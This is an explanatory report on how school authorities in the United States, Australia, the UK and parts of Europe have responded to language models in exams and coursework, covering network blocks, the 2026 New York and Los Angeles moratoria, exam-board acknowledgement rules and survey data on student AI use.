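# How school authorities have responded to language models in exams and coursework

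## Who controls school assessment, and what language models changed

Language models are programs that learn from very large amounts of text and write new text on request. Few people outside the field had used one before November 2022, when the American company OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot that answers questions and writes essays. Students began using it for assignments within months, according to Ballotpedia's *AI guidance issued by state departments of education* (2025), an online reference page on American school policy. Rivals such as Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude soon followed.

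Schools set a lot of written work that students do on their own, and in many countries some of it counts towards a qualification. Every education authority therefore had to decide how to respond to language models. An education authority here means any body with its own power over schools or qualifications: a ministry, a state or provincial department, a school district, an exam board or an exam regulator. An authority could block AI tools on school networks, write rules on permitted use, run software that estimates whether a model wrote a text, or penalise students who broke the rules. It could also have students write in class under a teacher's supervision, or check authorship by looking at drafts and questioning students aloud.

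Hardly any authority could choose freely among the possible responses, because the power to block language models on a school's network and the power to decide how students earn their final marks often belong to different bodies.

### What a mark is supposed to prove

In an exam, students work for a fixed time while an invigilator supervises and keeps out phones and notes. The mark is evidence of what a student can do alone on that day. Coursework is assessed work done outside a formal exam (England calls it non-exam assessment). It often runs over weeks and is meant to show things an exam can't, such as whether a student can choose a question, read around it, and draft and revise an answer. Students do some coursework in class while the teacher watches, but they finish take-home tasks out of the teacher's sight, and the school relies mostly on their word that the work is their own.

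A mark is useful only if the assessment is valid, meaning it measures the skill it is meant to measure, and the work is authentic, meaning it is the student's own. An essay on the causes of the First World War may be a very good test of historical argument, but a teacher can't use it to judge a student whose older sister wrote it. A two-hour handwritten exam leaves little doubt about who wrote the answer, but it is a poor test of whether that student can rework an argument over a month. Several of the measures that authorities have tried since 2022 improve authenticity but reduce validity.

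Some students cheated on coursework long before ChatGPT, by getting too much help from parents or tutors or by paying for essays. Mackinnon (2026) points out in *International approaches to the assessment of writing in the age of AI*, a paper for Scotland's exam body, Qualifications Scotland, that the body had long set limits on outside help. Language models made cheating easier. A ghostwritten essay used to take days and require money or a favour. A chatbot produces one in under a minute, usually for free, and will rewrite it in a plainer style if the first version looks too good. The text is also new, so a plagiarism checker, which searches for passages that match existing documents, has nothing to match it against.

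Language models can now write competent school essays and do most other homework, so quality is no longer much of a barrier to using them. Common Sense Media, an American nonprofit that studies children and media, gave homework assignments to AI Mode, the chatbot built into Google's search engine, and it completed all of them (*Teens in the AI Era*, 2026). Students no longer need to find a special website, because an ordinary search engine can do the work.

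How much this damages a qualification depends on how much of the final mark comes from unsupervised work, which varies widely. In England, as Mackinnon explains, the English GCSE, which students take at about 16, is graded entirely by exam. At A-level, two years later, coursework can make up to 20% of an English grade, through one or more pieces totalling 2,500 to 3,500 words. In the Australian state of New South Wales, school-based assessment makes up half of a student's result in the Higher School Certificate (HSC), the school-leaving qualification. Schools there had some freedom to decide how much of that half students did at home, according to Information Age's *NSW restricts take-home assessments over AI fears* (2026).

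Language models have caused most of their difficulty in coursework, especially take-home tasks, rather than in exams. As of June 2026 no member of the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries, allowed AI in exams, Mackinnon writes, and schools can enforce the ban by invigilating. Some systems, including Scotland's, allow limited use in coursework.

### Two powers, usually in different hands

Whoever runs a school's internet connection, laptops and accounts can block a website or license an approved alternative, but has no such control over students' own phones. Whoever controls a qualification can change the task, require supervision, allow or forbid AI, and punish students who ignore the rules. In principle these powers also cover work done at home, but somebody still has to find out whether students followed the rules.

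In Australia, state and territory governments own and manage the government schools, which had 65.1% of the country's students in 2022 (Clark 2023, *School education*, a guide for the Australian parliament). Separate state authorities decide how schools assess senior courses and what students must do to earn the senior certificate, according to *Senior secondary curriculum* by ACARA, the agency that writes the national curriculum.

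In New South Wales, the state education department runs the government schools and could block ChatGPT on their networks, as it did in early 2023. The block did not cover Catholic and independent schools, which run their own systems. The NSW Education Standards Authority (NESA) sets syllabuses and assessments for all schools in the state, so it could change the assessment rules across all three sectors, which the department could not. NESA's *What we do* calls the authority's combination of curriculum, assessment and school standards unique by international standards. On 16 September 2026, NESA announced changes to its rules on take-home tasks and AI that leave schools with a single take-home task in the school-based half of the HSC.

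The United Kingdom has four school systems, one for each nation, and England's divides power over qualifications further. Mackinnon describes the chain:

- The Department for Education sets the content of GCSE and A-level courses.
- Ofqual, the exam regulator, sets the assessment objectives and the conditions that exam boards must meet, including how much coursework a subject may have.
- Exam boards, of which AQA is the largest for these courses, write the detailed specifications.
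- The Joint Council for Qualifications (JCQ), to which most of the boards belong, publishes common guidance on AI, which also underpins practice in Wales and Northern Ireland.

Ofqual could in principle reduce coursework across a whole subject. An exam board can redesign a task or penalise a student, but it must follow Ofqual's conditions. Schools run their own networks, together with the councils and academy trusts (charities that run groups of state-funded schools) responsible for them. Scotland is outside the JCQ arrangement. Qualifications Scotland sets its own conditions of assessment, and has used this power to require students to write a first draft under supervision for their English writing portfolios.

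Germany leaves schooling to its 16 states, the Länder. Each has its own education ministry, which writes the curriculum and the rules for the Abitur, the exam-based certificate that gives access to university. A ministry can therefore change assessment rules for every school in its state at once. Towns and districts usually own the school buildings and pay for the equipment, so they share control over devices with the ministries. German schools were also less exposed to language models because a large share of the marks that count towards the Abitur comes from supervised written tests in class.

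The United States fits the pattern least well. The federal government has little say because schooling, including graduation requirements, is mainly a state and local matter, according to the U.S. Department of Education's *Federal Role in Education*. The 50 states had 13,303 operating school districts in 2023–24, according to *Operational and student membership status of public elementary and secondary schools* from NCES, the federal education statistics agency. Districts run the school networks and have much of the power over qualifications, because an American diploma rests mainly on passing courses. *Summary of State Graduation Requirements (2025)*, from FairTest, a group critical of standardised testing, counts 47 states that require students to pass a set number of courses. In each of them, the school or district decides who has passed.

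Only six states require the class of 2026 to pass exit exams. Those exams are already supervised, so language models have little effect on them. Course grades are more vulnerable, but states do not award them. That helps explain why state education departments have mostly limited themselves to nonbinding guidance for districts. *U.S. State Guidance on AI in K-12 Education* (Memon, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) counts 35 states and Puerto Rico as having issued guidance by the end of August 2026.

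An American district could in theory use every measure on the list, but many leave the hardest part to teachers. *In the US, Caution Rules on AI Ahead of K-12 School Year* (Mills Rodrigo, 2026) describes the policies of several of the largest districts. Chicago's list of approved tools leaves out ChatGPT and Claude. Houston lets students under 14 use approved tools only in class with staff supervising, and older students need a parent's consent and a teacher's permission. Orange County in Florida forbids students to submit graded assignments that AI produced, but it leaves teachers to work out how students may use AI in class. In practice, teachers often have to decide for themselves whether a take-home essay is still worth setting.

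### How many students use AI, and how many know the rules

In American surveys, the share of students using AI for schoolwork has risen quickly. The Pew Research Center found that 13% of teenagers had used ChatGPT for schoolwork in 2023 and 26% in 2024. In autumn 2025 it asked about chatbots in general, and the figure was 54%, according to The Star's *More than half of teens use chatbots for schoolwork, survey finds* (2026). The broader question accounts for some of that last rise, but probably not most of it. The research organisation RAND, which surveys students from middle school to college, found that use of AI for homework rose from 48% in May 2025 to 62% that December, according to MeriTalk's *AI use for homework jumps, schools urged to clarify rules* (2026). Common Sense Media surveyed 1,017 teenagers aged 13 to 17 in April and May 2026 and put the figure at 70%.

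How students use the tools matters more for assessment than how many have tried them. Among the teenagers who use AI for schoolwork, 25% told Common Sense Media that they sometimes use an answer unchanged. That is roughly one American teenager in six. Another 31% (some of them the same people) rewrite the answer to sound like themselves, which a teacher would find hardest to spot. Milder uses are more common, with 45% asking for ideas on how to start and 43% checking an answer they have already worked out.

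These numbers don't measure cheating, because the survey covered all schoolwork, including ungraded work, and some teachers will have allowed AI. Misuse here means using AI in assessed work in a way the task's rules forbid, or failing to declare its use when the rules require it. Students may also disagree with their teachers about what counts as cheating. *Student use of AI for homework rises* (eSchool News, 2026) reports that only 45% of students in RAND's survey thought getting direct answers to homework was cheating.

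Students can knowingly break a rule only if they know what it is, and surveys differ on how many say their school has rules on AI. In Gallup's *The AI Paradox* (2026), 74% of school students said their school had rules on AI, up from 51% a year earlier. In RAND's survey, only about a third reported a schoolwide policy. Part of the gap comes from RAND's college students, who were especially likely to say that the rules varied by teacher. Another part probably comes from the wording of the questions, since a student whose English teacher bans AI and whose chemistry teacher encourages it could accurately say that the school has rules but no schoolwide policy.

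Two surveys from Common Sense Media show a similar gap. In Common Sense Media's *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026), 73% of children aged 9 to 17 said that their school or a teacher had told them what they should and should not use AI for. A few weeks later only 44% of the teenagers in the schoolwork survey said that a teacher had ever discussed this in class. The teenagers also described their own school's position:

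| Answer | Share of US teenagers, spring 2026 |
|---|---|
| AI is allowed, and I understand the rules | 33% |
| I don't know or don't understand the rules | 35% |
| AI is banned | 23% |
| The school doesn't seem to have rules | 9% |

Most American students now attend a school with some kind of rule, but a large minority do not know what it is. A further 28% of the teenagers surveyed said the rules vary a lot from teacher to teacher.

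Teachers are not much better informed. Gallup polled 2,069 public school teachers in February and March 2026, and *Most Teachers Receive No Formal Guidance on AI Use* (Ash and Senseman, 2026) reports that 18% had received formal guidance on AI from their administrators. Another 48% had only informal guidance, such as a conversation, and 34% had none. The questions were about teachers' own work, such as planning lessons and grading, so the answers are little direct evidence about rules for students. Nearly every state guidance document that Memon and colleagues read mentions academic integrity, but *As students use AI to cheat, state guidelines offer teachers little help* (Altavena, 2026) reports that few offer concrete ways to prevent or detect cheating.

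A teacher may then suspect that an essay is too good to be the student's own work but have no procedure to follow. The same doubt can arise in Sydney or Berlin. This raises the questions of whether anyone can reliably detect misuse in unsupervised work, and whether schools can trust AI-text detectors, which score how likely it is that a model wrote a text, enough to punish a student. Another question is whether the many authorities that faced this problem at the same time learned from one another or each started from scratch.

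## Blocking AI tools on school networks and devices

Many authorities first responded to ChatGPT by blocking it. School networks already had filters, so a district could add a chatbot to its list of forbidden sites without changing a syllabus or training teachers. A block mostly covers only the networks, accounts and devices that the school runs, whereas a rule against using AI in assessed work also applies to essays written at home, even if it is hard to enforce there.

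### How a block works

The oldest tool is the web filter, software that sorts websites and apps into categories and blocks those the district prohibits. Los Angeles Unified, the second-largest school district in the United States, uses a filter from the company Lightspeed. Dale (2026) reports in *LAUSD students barred from AI use* that it blocks everything in the AI category on the district's Chromebooks, the cheap laptops running Google software that many American schools issue to students. The district has a comparable tool for its tablets.

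A filter on a school's network works only in the building. The Los Angeles filter also applies to the student's account, so a student who signs in to a district profile on a family laptop still can't open ChatGPT. The filter stops applying on that laptop when the student signs out.

New York City's block on ChatGPT allowed exceptions. Banks, then the city's schools chancellor, explained in his May 2023 essay *ChatGPT caught NYC schools off guard* that the city had put ChatGPT in the same category as YouTube, Netflix and Roblox. Schools could ask the education department to unblock ChatGPT for them.

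Districts also control the accounts that students use for Google's or Microsoft's school software. Administrators decide which services those accounts include, but the company sets the defaults and any age limit. Microsoft's Copilot chatbot is off by default for school students, and administrators can turn it on only for those aged 13 and over. In August 2026, Google opened Gemini inside Google Classroom, its platform for setting and collecting work, to students of all ages, having previously limited it to those aged 18 and over. Jiang (2026) reports in *Schools Caught Flat-Footed After Google Makes Gemini Chatbot Available to All Students* that districts that had already switched Gemini off for students saw no change, but the rest had to decide almost at once whether to prohibit it. Google pointed out that it had announced the change in June, but one Ohio principal still learned of it from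 a news story.

Browser settings also affect students' access to AI. An English teacher in Los Angeles noticed that students who had struggled all semester were suddenly getting A's on tests. A student then showed him Google Lens, an image-search tool that Google had made easier to reach in its Chrome browser. LAist's *His students suddenly started getting A's* reports that the student dragged a bubble over a question and an AI answer appeared in a sidebar, without typing or leaving the page. Administrators can disable Lens on school Chromebooks, but Los Angeles had chosen to keep it for students who had completed a lesson on digital literacy. The tool disappeared from the teacher's classes only after he complained.

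Reading programmes and other products that schools bought for different reasons now include AI, and a web filter can't easily separate the AI features from the rest. A district can instead use its contract with the supplier to ask for those features to be turned off, and stop using the product if the supplier refuses.

### What a block cannot reach

Students with a phone and mobile data can reach AI tools without using the school's network. In 2026 Los Angeles officials acknowledged that they could not stop students from using AI for schoolwork on their own devices. Noelle Ellerson Ng of the School Superintendents Association said in Stateline's *As AI use in schools grows, lawmakers and districts scramble* that a school is only "one personal device away" from having AI inside it.

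A student in class has few ways to reach a chatbot if the school blocks AI on its laptops and also enforces a phone ban. Education Week (2026) counts at least 37 states, plus the District of Columbia, that require districts to restrict phones. Neither the blocks nor the bans prevent students from using AI in the evening, when they write much of their coursework.

AI tools in search engines are harder to block. In its July 2026 assessment, Common Sense Media (2026) found no setting that would let students use Google Search without the AI Overview summary above the results and the AI Mode chatbot. A school could either block google.com or accept both. PBS News notes that students can reach AI Mode on school-issued Chromebooks and that it can do their homework for them.

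Some districts found partial remedies. The president of the American Association of School Librarians told K-12 Dive that many of her colleagues around the country had blocked students from conversing with the AI summary on school devices. Los Angeles initially told students not to interact with the summary, but Klein (2026), in *AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything*, points out that students can't easily disregard an answer they have already seen.

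The same article lists other products that use generative AI, which produces new text or images. They include the design tool Canva, PowerPoint, translation apps and software that reads text aloud. Microsoft and Google now also offer writing assistants in their word processors. Victor Lee, an education professor at Stanford University, told Klein that even predictive text now sometimes uses generative AI. He thinks districts that announce a ban mostly mean to block chatbots and tools that write essays or solve maths problems, and he expects disputes over less clear cases.

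### The first blocks and how they ended

Los Angeles acted first, blocking ChatGPT on all its networks and devices in December 2022 to "protect academic honesty" while it weighed the risks and benefits, according to Chalkbeat's *New York City schools blocked ChatGPT*. A spokeswoman for New York City, the country's largest district, told Government Technology that the district blocked the site the same month because schools had asked it to. The district confirmed the block publicly in January 2023.

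When New York blocked ChatGPT, the department cited harm to learning and doubts about the safety and accuracy of its output, adding that quick answers do not build critical thinking. The statement did not mention cheating, which people tend to remember as the reason for the block. Teachers were worried about cheating, though, and Banks later wrote that "potential misuse" had been part of the reason. The department knew the block was limited. Chalkbeat reported at the time that students could still open ChatGPT on any other device or network.

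Seattle, Oakland and Baltimore County also blocked the site. Chicago and Philadelphia did not.

New York reversed course after about five months. In his May 2023 essay, Banks wrote that "knee-jerk fear" had obscured what the technology could do for students who would grow up to work with it. He described a Queens middle school where students asked ChatGPT questions and then researched whether its answers were accurate. That October the city announced an AI Policy Lab to guide its approach. Klein (2023) noted in *180 Degree Turn* that this about-face came less than a year after the ban. In Los Angeles, the superintendent was considering a more permissive policy by August 2023. The district eventually allowed students aged 13 and over to use AI under supervision after a lesson in digital citizenship. In 2024 it also launched its own chatbot, Ed, at a cost of nearly $3 million, but shelved it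 three months later when the company behind it laid off half its staff.

Banks argued that the block sent the wrong signal about a technology that students needed to understand. His argument did not depend on whether the block had reduced cheating. He gave no figures on that and did not claim that the block had failed to reduce it.

### Australia's split

At the start of the Australian school year in early 2023, New South Wales, Queensland, Victoria, Western Australia and Tasmania blocked ChatGPT for students in government schools. South Australia did not, and its education department worked with Microsoft on its own chatbot, EdChat. EdChat runs on OpenAI's models, but the department controls the system, filters harmful content and keeps students' conversations out of the models' training data.

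From the middle of 2023 the department tested EdChat in eight high schools with about 1,500 students, at first for eight weeks, and later extended the trial to more schools. To judge whether the chatbot was safe and useful, it looked at what students asked, how well the filters worked and what teachers thought of it. These were sensible checks before giving teenagers a chatbot, but they reveal little about academic integrity. The trial did not compare coursework in EdChat schools with coursework elsewhere, and the states that blocked ChatGPT do not appear to have published any evaluation of their blocks. Neighbouring Australian states made opposite decisions in the same month, which was close to a natural experiment, but nobody collected the data on misuse needed to learn from it.

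Authorities began to ease the blocks within a year. In October 2023 Australia's education ministers approved a national framework for using generative AI in schools from 2024. New South Wales then built NSWEduChat, its own equivalent of EdChat, and began trying it in 16 schools in early 2024. It designed the tool to respond with guiding questions rather than write students' essays.

A state can block commercial chatbots while providing an approved one, and the two measures work together fairly well. Students get the help the department thinks is good for them, on a system it can monitor. But a student who wants a finished essay has no reason to ask a chatbot that won't write one when ChatGPT is available on a phone at home.

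### New York and Los Angeles restrict AI again

By early 2026 New York was heading towards wider use of AI. In March the department published draft guidance that sorted uses of AI by traffic-light colours and left most student use to teachers' judgement. Parents and teachers objected strongly. According to News 12 New York, 29 City Council members signed a letter asking the mayor and the chancellor for an immediate pause. *America's Two Largest School Districts Impose AI Moratoriums* (Mills Rodrigo, 2026) reports that the new chancellor, Kamar Samuels, conceded that the draft had "missed the mark". The district also paused software purchases over the summer.

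On 2 September 2026 New York City's mayor, Zohran Mamdani, announced a one-year moratorium on generative AI for students from 2-K (a programme for two-year-olds) to eighth grade (age about 13). The moratorium covers nearly 600,000 students, two-thirds of the school system, according to the New York City Mayor's Office's *Mayor Mamdani and Chancellor Samuels Put Students First* (2026). There are exceptions for students with disabilities, students learning English and students on career programmes such as computer science. Companion chatbots, which offer emotional support or company, are banned in every grade.

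Up to 50,000 high school students can take part in five pilots of AI tools, in no more than five classes per school and under the direct supervision of a trained teacher. Students can use Quill, a tool for close reading and the use of evidence, for up to 15 minutes a week, and Edia, a maths coach, for up to 20. None of the pilots uses a general chatbot. All high school students also take two 45-minute lessons a year on how AI works and where it goes wrong. Teachers may still use AI to plan lessons, but not to grade.

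The city also said that it would switch off the AI in about 38 products or stop using them. At the launch, an adviser said that one of them, the reading tutor Amira, would lose its AI features (New York City Mayor's Office, *Mayor Mamdani Holds Press Conference To Make Education Announcement With Chancellor Samuels*, 2026). Chalkbeat later obtained the list, which included a chatbot that the department had built (*NYC barred 38 AI tools in schools*, 2026). Some of the companies dispute their inclusion, much as Lee had predicted.

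Los Angeles announced its own moratorium the same day. At the first meeting of a school board committee on AI, officials said that students could no longer use generative AI on district devices. The board members on the committee had not known about the decision. Senior administrators had acted on their own authority, in the spirit of the board's unanimous vote in June to limit screen time, according to *LAUSD Adopts Moratorium on Student AI Use* (Blume, 2026). Parents who had come to demand a moratorium changed their speeches at the podium to give thanks.

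The Los Angeles measure is broader than New York's because it covers all of the district's roughly 378,000 students, in every grade, for the 2026–27 school year. Teachers can still use AI on district devices. K-12 Dive reports that the committee is due to recommend a longer-term policy to the board by the end of the school year.

### From cheating to screen time

Los Angeles cited cheating when it blocked ChatGPT in 2022, but in 2026 cheating was hardly part of the official case in either city. Mamdani spoke about human connection, children's data and companies' profits. He said he had not yet seen a study showing that AI benefits elementary or middle school students, apart from research sponsored by companies that stand to gain. Samuels argued that children learn by struggling with problems and that no app can do this for them. Los Angeles presented its moratorium as an extension of its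 limits on screens.

A reporter at the New York launch raised cheating and asked what the city would give teachers to deal with students who use AI at home. Samuels replied that the policy would limit use in school, and that the city would keep helping teachers combat outside use and keep talking to parents. He named no specific tool. Asked how schools would enforce the moratorium in class, Mamdani said he trusted teachers, principals and superintendents to do it.

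Parents drove the restrictions this time. A coalition of parents, teachers and students in New York and the group Schools Beyond Screens in Los Angeles had both campaigned for a complete moratorium on AI in classrooms. They drew on a wider reaction against school technology that had already led to phone bans and screen-time limits. Seven states, some Republican and some Democratic, had passed laws in 2026 on school-issued devices and digital tools (Klein, 2026, *New York, Los Angeles Restrict Student AI Use*).

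Smaller districts had other reasons for blocking AI tools. Axios' *BVSD blocks ChatGPT over new safety concerns* (2026) reports that Boulder Valley in Colorado blocked ChatGPT in March 2026 because of two new or planned features, an adult mode and group chats that the district could not monitor. Stateline's *The country's two largest school districts have restricted AI for students* (2026) also mentions blocks or limits in Kansas, Minnesota, Texas and Washington.

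### Chicago and the dispute with Google

Chicago did not block ChatGPT in 2023, but by 2026 it faced the same pressure as New York and Los Angeles. A parent group, Illinois Families for Public Schools, asked candidates in that November's school board election to pledge a three-year ban on AI. Chalkbeat's *Chicago school board candidates sign pledge to ban AI use in schools* (2026) reports that roughly half of the 45 candidates signed. The pledge covered educators as well as students, so it went further than the other two cities had.

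By early November, Chicago's school district had blocked students' access to generative AI, including ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, without waiting for the new board. Google then said that schools banning AI would also be unable to use its search engine, because AI was so deeply embedded in it. *Google warned school districts about disabling AI mode for its search engine* (Seminera, 2026) covered the protests that followed on 11 November outside Google's Chicago office and in Cambridge, Massachusetts. A district spokesperson said that Chicago was looking for a way to suppress the AI summaries itself, and would look to other search engines if it couldn't.

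On 3 December the district's chief information officer, Ed Wagner, told a board committee that his office would update its filters that night, test them for a week and then remove AI summaries from Google Search across the district. *Parents Push Limits on AI, Screens* (Kelleher, 2026) reports that Los Angeles has already done this. Districts may therefore be able to remove the summaries with their own filters, even though Google offers no setting for it, at least until Google next changes its search page. The committee heard nothing about a three-year moratorium, and the newly elected board had not yet taken office.

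### Do blocks reduce misuse?

Nobody knows whether blocking AI tools reduces misuse. None of the American districts or Australian states described here has published a count of misuse before and after its block, and no study seems to have compared schools that blocked AI with similar schools that did not. Justin Reich, who studies education technology at MIT, told Stateline that few items in any of the current AI documents for schools, including moratoria, would land in the "we have evidence" column.

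Without data, the best guide to a block's effect is where students do the work. For an essay written at home, a block on school devices should make little difference to anyone with a phone or a family computer. It may stop students whose only computer is a school Chromebook, in which case poorer students lose a way to cheat that richer students keep. PACE, a California education policy research centre, has called the early anti-cheating blocks outdated because AI is cheap, widespread and already on many students' phones.

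New York's moratorium is also limited as a way to prevent cheating because it is strictest up to eighth grade, while the marks that count towards an American diploma come mostly from high school. High school students can use only the approved tools in class, but the policy does not cover their homework.

The case for blocks is much stronger when students write or sit tests on school laptops in front of a teacher. One teacher can't watch 30 screens, and the Lens episode showed how little a student needs to do to get an answer unnoticed. That is only one teacher's experience, and it is unclear from the article whether marks fell again once Lens had gone. Still, disabling such tools during a test is easy and sensible. Another Los Angeles teacher solved the same problem by going back to pencil and paper for tests, homework and classwork. Any school that moves coursework into the classroom and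 lets students type it will need a block of some kind.

A block may also show students that their school is not relaxed about AI use, which could help because many American teenagers in 2026 did not know or understand their school's rules. This effect is plausible but untested. A block could also backfire if students conclude that the district objects only to AI on its own machines.

### The other reasons for a block

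Most supporters of the 2026 moratoria would not be troubled by any of this, because cheating isn't their main concern. Their strongest argument is about the early grades. A child who can't yet write a paragraph can't judge one that a chatbot wrote, and may never learn to write one if the chatbot is always there. Robert Carroll, a New York State Assembly member who has introduced a bill to keep most AI out of classrooms up to eighth grade, uses AI in his own work, but he distinguishes between giving a tool to adults and giving it to children who have yet to master the skills it replaces. Children do most of this learning during school hours, so a block that works only then still achieves much of what he wants.

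Axios' *AI backlash comes to the classroom* reports that some studies found personalised AI tutors improve learning, while others linked AI-assisted essay writing to weaker critical thinking. These findings give districts a reason to be selective about AI tools, but only weak support for banning all of them.

Kelly Clancy, who leads the New York group Parents for AI Caution in Educational Spaces, argues that restrictions can push companies to remove the most problematic features from their products. Large districts have leverage because they are big customers, and New York has told its suppliers to disable their AI or lose their place in its schools. Chicago's dispute with Google is a harder test, because the district depends on Google's search engine and laptops, which gives Google leverage too.

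Another argument for blocking is that it gives school authorities time to decide on a policy. Robbie Torney of Common Sense Media said of Google's Gemini rollout that it "defaults to adoption rather than permission", and a block reverses that default. Kelly Gonez, who chairs the Los Angeles committee, did not expect the pause to last forever but valued the chance to think the policy through.

Jean-Claude Brizard, a former New York principal who runs the education nonprofit Digital Promise, makes the most serious objection. He told Klein that children in better-off families will learn to use AI at home anyway, and that poor children will suffer. Janice Jackson, a former head of Chicago's schools, worries about losing tools that help students with special needs or those learning English. New York's exceptions partly address her concern but not Brizard's, and the two AI lessons a year are only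 for high school students.

New York has promised a public report on the effects of its moratorium and pilots from a new coalition of students, teachers, parents and experts. The announcement does not mention measuring how students use AI at home.

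## Rules on when students may use AI

The rules for each piece of work determine what students may do with a chatbot at home, even if the school blocks chatbots on its own devices. The same use can therefore be allowed in one class and count as cheating in another. For example, one history teacher may tell students to ask ChatGPT for arguments while another forbids it.

Exam boards can penalise a student who didn't realise that a rule covered AI. *AI Use in Assessments* (2025), the UK exam boards' joint guidance published by JCQ, describes a business student who used ChatGPT for part of the coursework. The student argued that this was no different from asking a teacher for advice, and that the teacher's help had been "too infrequent". The school had warned the class about plagiarism but had never mentioned AI. The exam board still gave the student no marks for the affected parts.

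### One essay under four kinds of rule

Suppose a 17-year-old has two weeks to write 1,500 words at home on whether Germany was mainly to blame for the First World War. She has to find out what happened, decide what she thinks, plan the essay, draft it and tidy up the prose. A language model can do all of this, and the common kinds of rule differ in how much of it she must do herself.

If the teacher forbids AI altogether, the student works from the textbook, the library and ordinary websites. She can't ask a chatbot to explain the Schlieffen Plan, Germany's pre-war plan for attacking France, even just to understand it. The rule leaves open whether AI summaries in search results and suggestions from her word processor count, so a teacher who means to ban only chatbots has to say so.

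A teacher may instead allow AI only for ideas and planning. The student could then ask for the strongest arguments on each side, the points on which historians disagree and a suggested order for her paragraphs, but she would write every sentence herself. However, much of the work in a history essay is planning. If she asks for a detailed outline, the model will supply a thesis, a claim for each paragraph and supporting evidence. She would then mainly be writing up the model's argument, when the task was probably meant to make her develop her own.

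Under a rule that allows AI with acknowledgement, a student can include a chatbot-written paragraph on Anglo-German naval rivalry, provided she labels it and names the tool. The teacher then knows which paragraph the chatbot wrote, but still has to decide how many marks it is worth.

If the teacher allows AI throughout, the model can research, plan and draft the whole essay, and the student is responsible for the result. Marking that essay in the usual way would reveal little about the student's own ability, so the teacher also has to mark something else, such as the student's corrections to the model's draft or answers to questions about it.

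Some authorities have turned these distinctions into scales that teachers can apply to a task. Washington State's guidance sorts assignments by how much AI help students may have, starting from none. New York City's traffic-light draft was another scale. A scale gives teachers and students shared terms for what a task allows, but someone still has to choose the level for each task.

### What the exam boards allow

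JCQ's guidance bans AI in exams, and schools must make sure that students who type their answers can't access it on their laptops. Some coursework tasks let students use the internet for research or while they write, and in those tasks they may use AI as a source if they acknowledge it properly.

To acknowledge using AI in an essay, a student must name the tool and give the date it produced the text. She must also keep an uneditable copy of her questions and its answers, such as a screenshot, and briefly explain how she used them. She submits all of this with the essay so that the teacher can compare them. Writing only "ChatGPT" in the bibliography isn't enough, just as a student couldn't cite "Google" for something she found on a website.

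Properly acknowledging AI use protects a student from an accusation of malpractice, but it earns no marks. JCQ tells markers not to reward anything that students have not achieved independently, and gives an A-level history essay as an example. The candidate has cited the AI tools correctly, and the essay is clear, shows some understanding and attempts to discuss differing views. At first reading it fits the band worth 17 to 24 marks. But JCQ considers that the candidate relied too heavily on AI, so the marker can't simply give the essay the marks it would earn if the candidate had written it alone.

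The rule is therefore closer to a ban than it appears. JCQ counts paraphrasing AI text as misuse if the work is no longer the student's own, and also having AI do the analysis or evaluation. The history student could acknowledge the paragraph on naval rivalry and lose only the credit for it. If she took her whole argument from a chatbot and rewrote it in her own words without saying so, that would be misuse.

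Some students don't recognise the tool they are using as AI. An A-level art student did research in their own language and translated it into English with DeepL, a translation program, for their coursework sketchbook. The student admitted knowing the rules did not allow this, but said they had not realised that DeepL used AI. The board gave the component no marks because the student had not acknowledged the tool and had signed a declaration that the work was their own.

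JCQ leaves some of the detail to schools and exam boards. Every school must have a malpractice policy that covers when students may use AI and how they should acknowledge it. According to Mackinnon, the exam board AQA puts its advice on AI for each subject in the course specifications.

The International Baccalaureate, whose diploma students take in schools around the world, reached a similar position early. It announced in 2023 that it would not ban ChatGPT and that students had to credit any text it produced, as they would a quotation. It has also made teaching materials for its Theory of Knowledge course in which students examine AI output critically. Mackinnon chose New Zealand for comparison partly because its policy is favourable to AI, but New Zealand too keeps AI out of exams, which are meant to show what students can do alone.

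### When the teacher decides

Most American schools have no exam board to set a common rule for coursework. In *Study*, an article for the education news site EdSurge, Britten (2026) sorted the published AI policies of 122 districts and schools in 38 states into five levels.

| Level | Typical policy | Share of the 122 |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Encouraged | The district promotes AI for learning and gives students open access | 3.3% |
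| 2. Guided | A formal framework sets out approved uses, with training for students and staff | 27.9% |
| 3. Teacher decides | Students may use AI only if the teacher explicitly authorises it | 44.3% |
| 4. Restrictive | Tight limits or approved tools only, with an emphasis on penalties | 17.2% |
| 5. Prohibited | Students have no authorised way to use AI | 7.4% |

The 44.3% amounts to 54 districts and schools. Britten calls the collection a structured sample and does not claim that it covers the whole country, so the figure is a rough guide to American practice. It may understate how often teachers decide, because some restrictive Level 4 policies also allow AI with a teacher's permission. The article's summary gives the share that restrict or prohibit AI as nearly 30%, but Levels 4 and 5 add up to 24.6%.

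Britten, who runs the AI and Education Studio, describes the most permissive districts as leading and calls prohibition "a holding pattern". The counts are useful whether or not more AI means more progress.

In a Level 3 district, a high school student with six teachers may have six rules to remember. Her history teacher might allow AI for planning while her English teacher allows none. In biology she can use it if she acknowledges it, in maths she can check her answers with it, and in Spanish she can't use a translator. Her art teacher hasn't mentioned AI. Under a Level 3 policy she can't use it without explicit permission, but she could easily assume she can. Any of the six teachers can also change the rule for the next assignment. This may help explain why so many American teenagers don't know or understand their school's rules.

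Two students taking the same history course with different teachers can get the same grade for essays written with very different amounts of AI help, and the transcript shows only the grade. This matters a great deal where a diploma depends mainly on course grades. Britten worries more about unequal teaching, since students whose teachers favor AI learn to use it while others in the same school don't.

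Districts still have good reason to leave some of the decision to teachers. A history teacher knows whether an essay is meant to give students practice in building an argument or evaluating sources, and AI harms one of those purposes far more than the other. A district can leave room for that judgment while setting a default for teachers who don't state a rule and requiring everyone to use the same terms.

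Norway has a similar problem between municipalities. In a committee report to the Stortinget, the Norwegian parliament, members from three parties pointed out that some municipalities ban AI completely while others try to accommodate it. They wanted students to be able to count on equal grading across the country.

In 2024, Denmark advised leaders of upper secondary schools to set common, concrete rules for their school, so that teachers and students don't have to decide alone what is allowed, according to *Recommendations for the use of generative artificial intelligence in teaching*, a summary by Cedefop, the EU's agency for vocational training. Teachers should then discuss with students how, when and why they can use AI in each subject. A year later, Denmark gave primary and lower secondary schools similar advice and added that they should tell parents about their approach, according to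 Eurydice's *Denmark* (2025).

Despite this guidance, a national organisation of upper secondary students complained in August 2026 that clear guidelines were still missing, according to the Danish newspaper B.T.'s *Gymnasieelever ser gråzoner ved AI og inviterer minister til møde* (2026).

### Denmark tries AI in real exams

Danish students may not use generative AI in an exam unless the rules for that exam allow it. This default comes from the exam order of January 2026, as reproduced in *Skematisk oversigt over tilladte hjælpemidler* (2026), an overview from the education ministry (Børne- og Undervisningsministeriet). The exception lets the ministry try different rules in one subject at a time.

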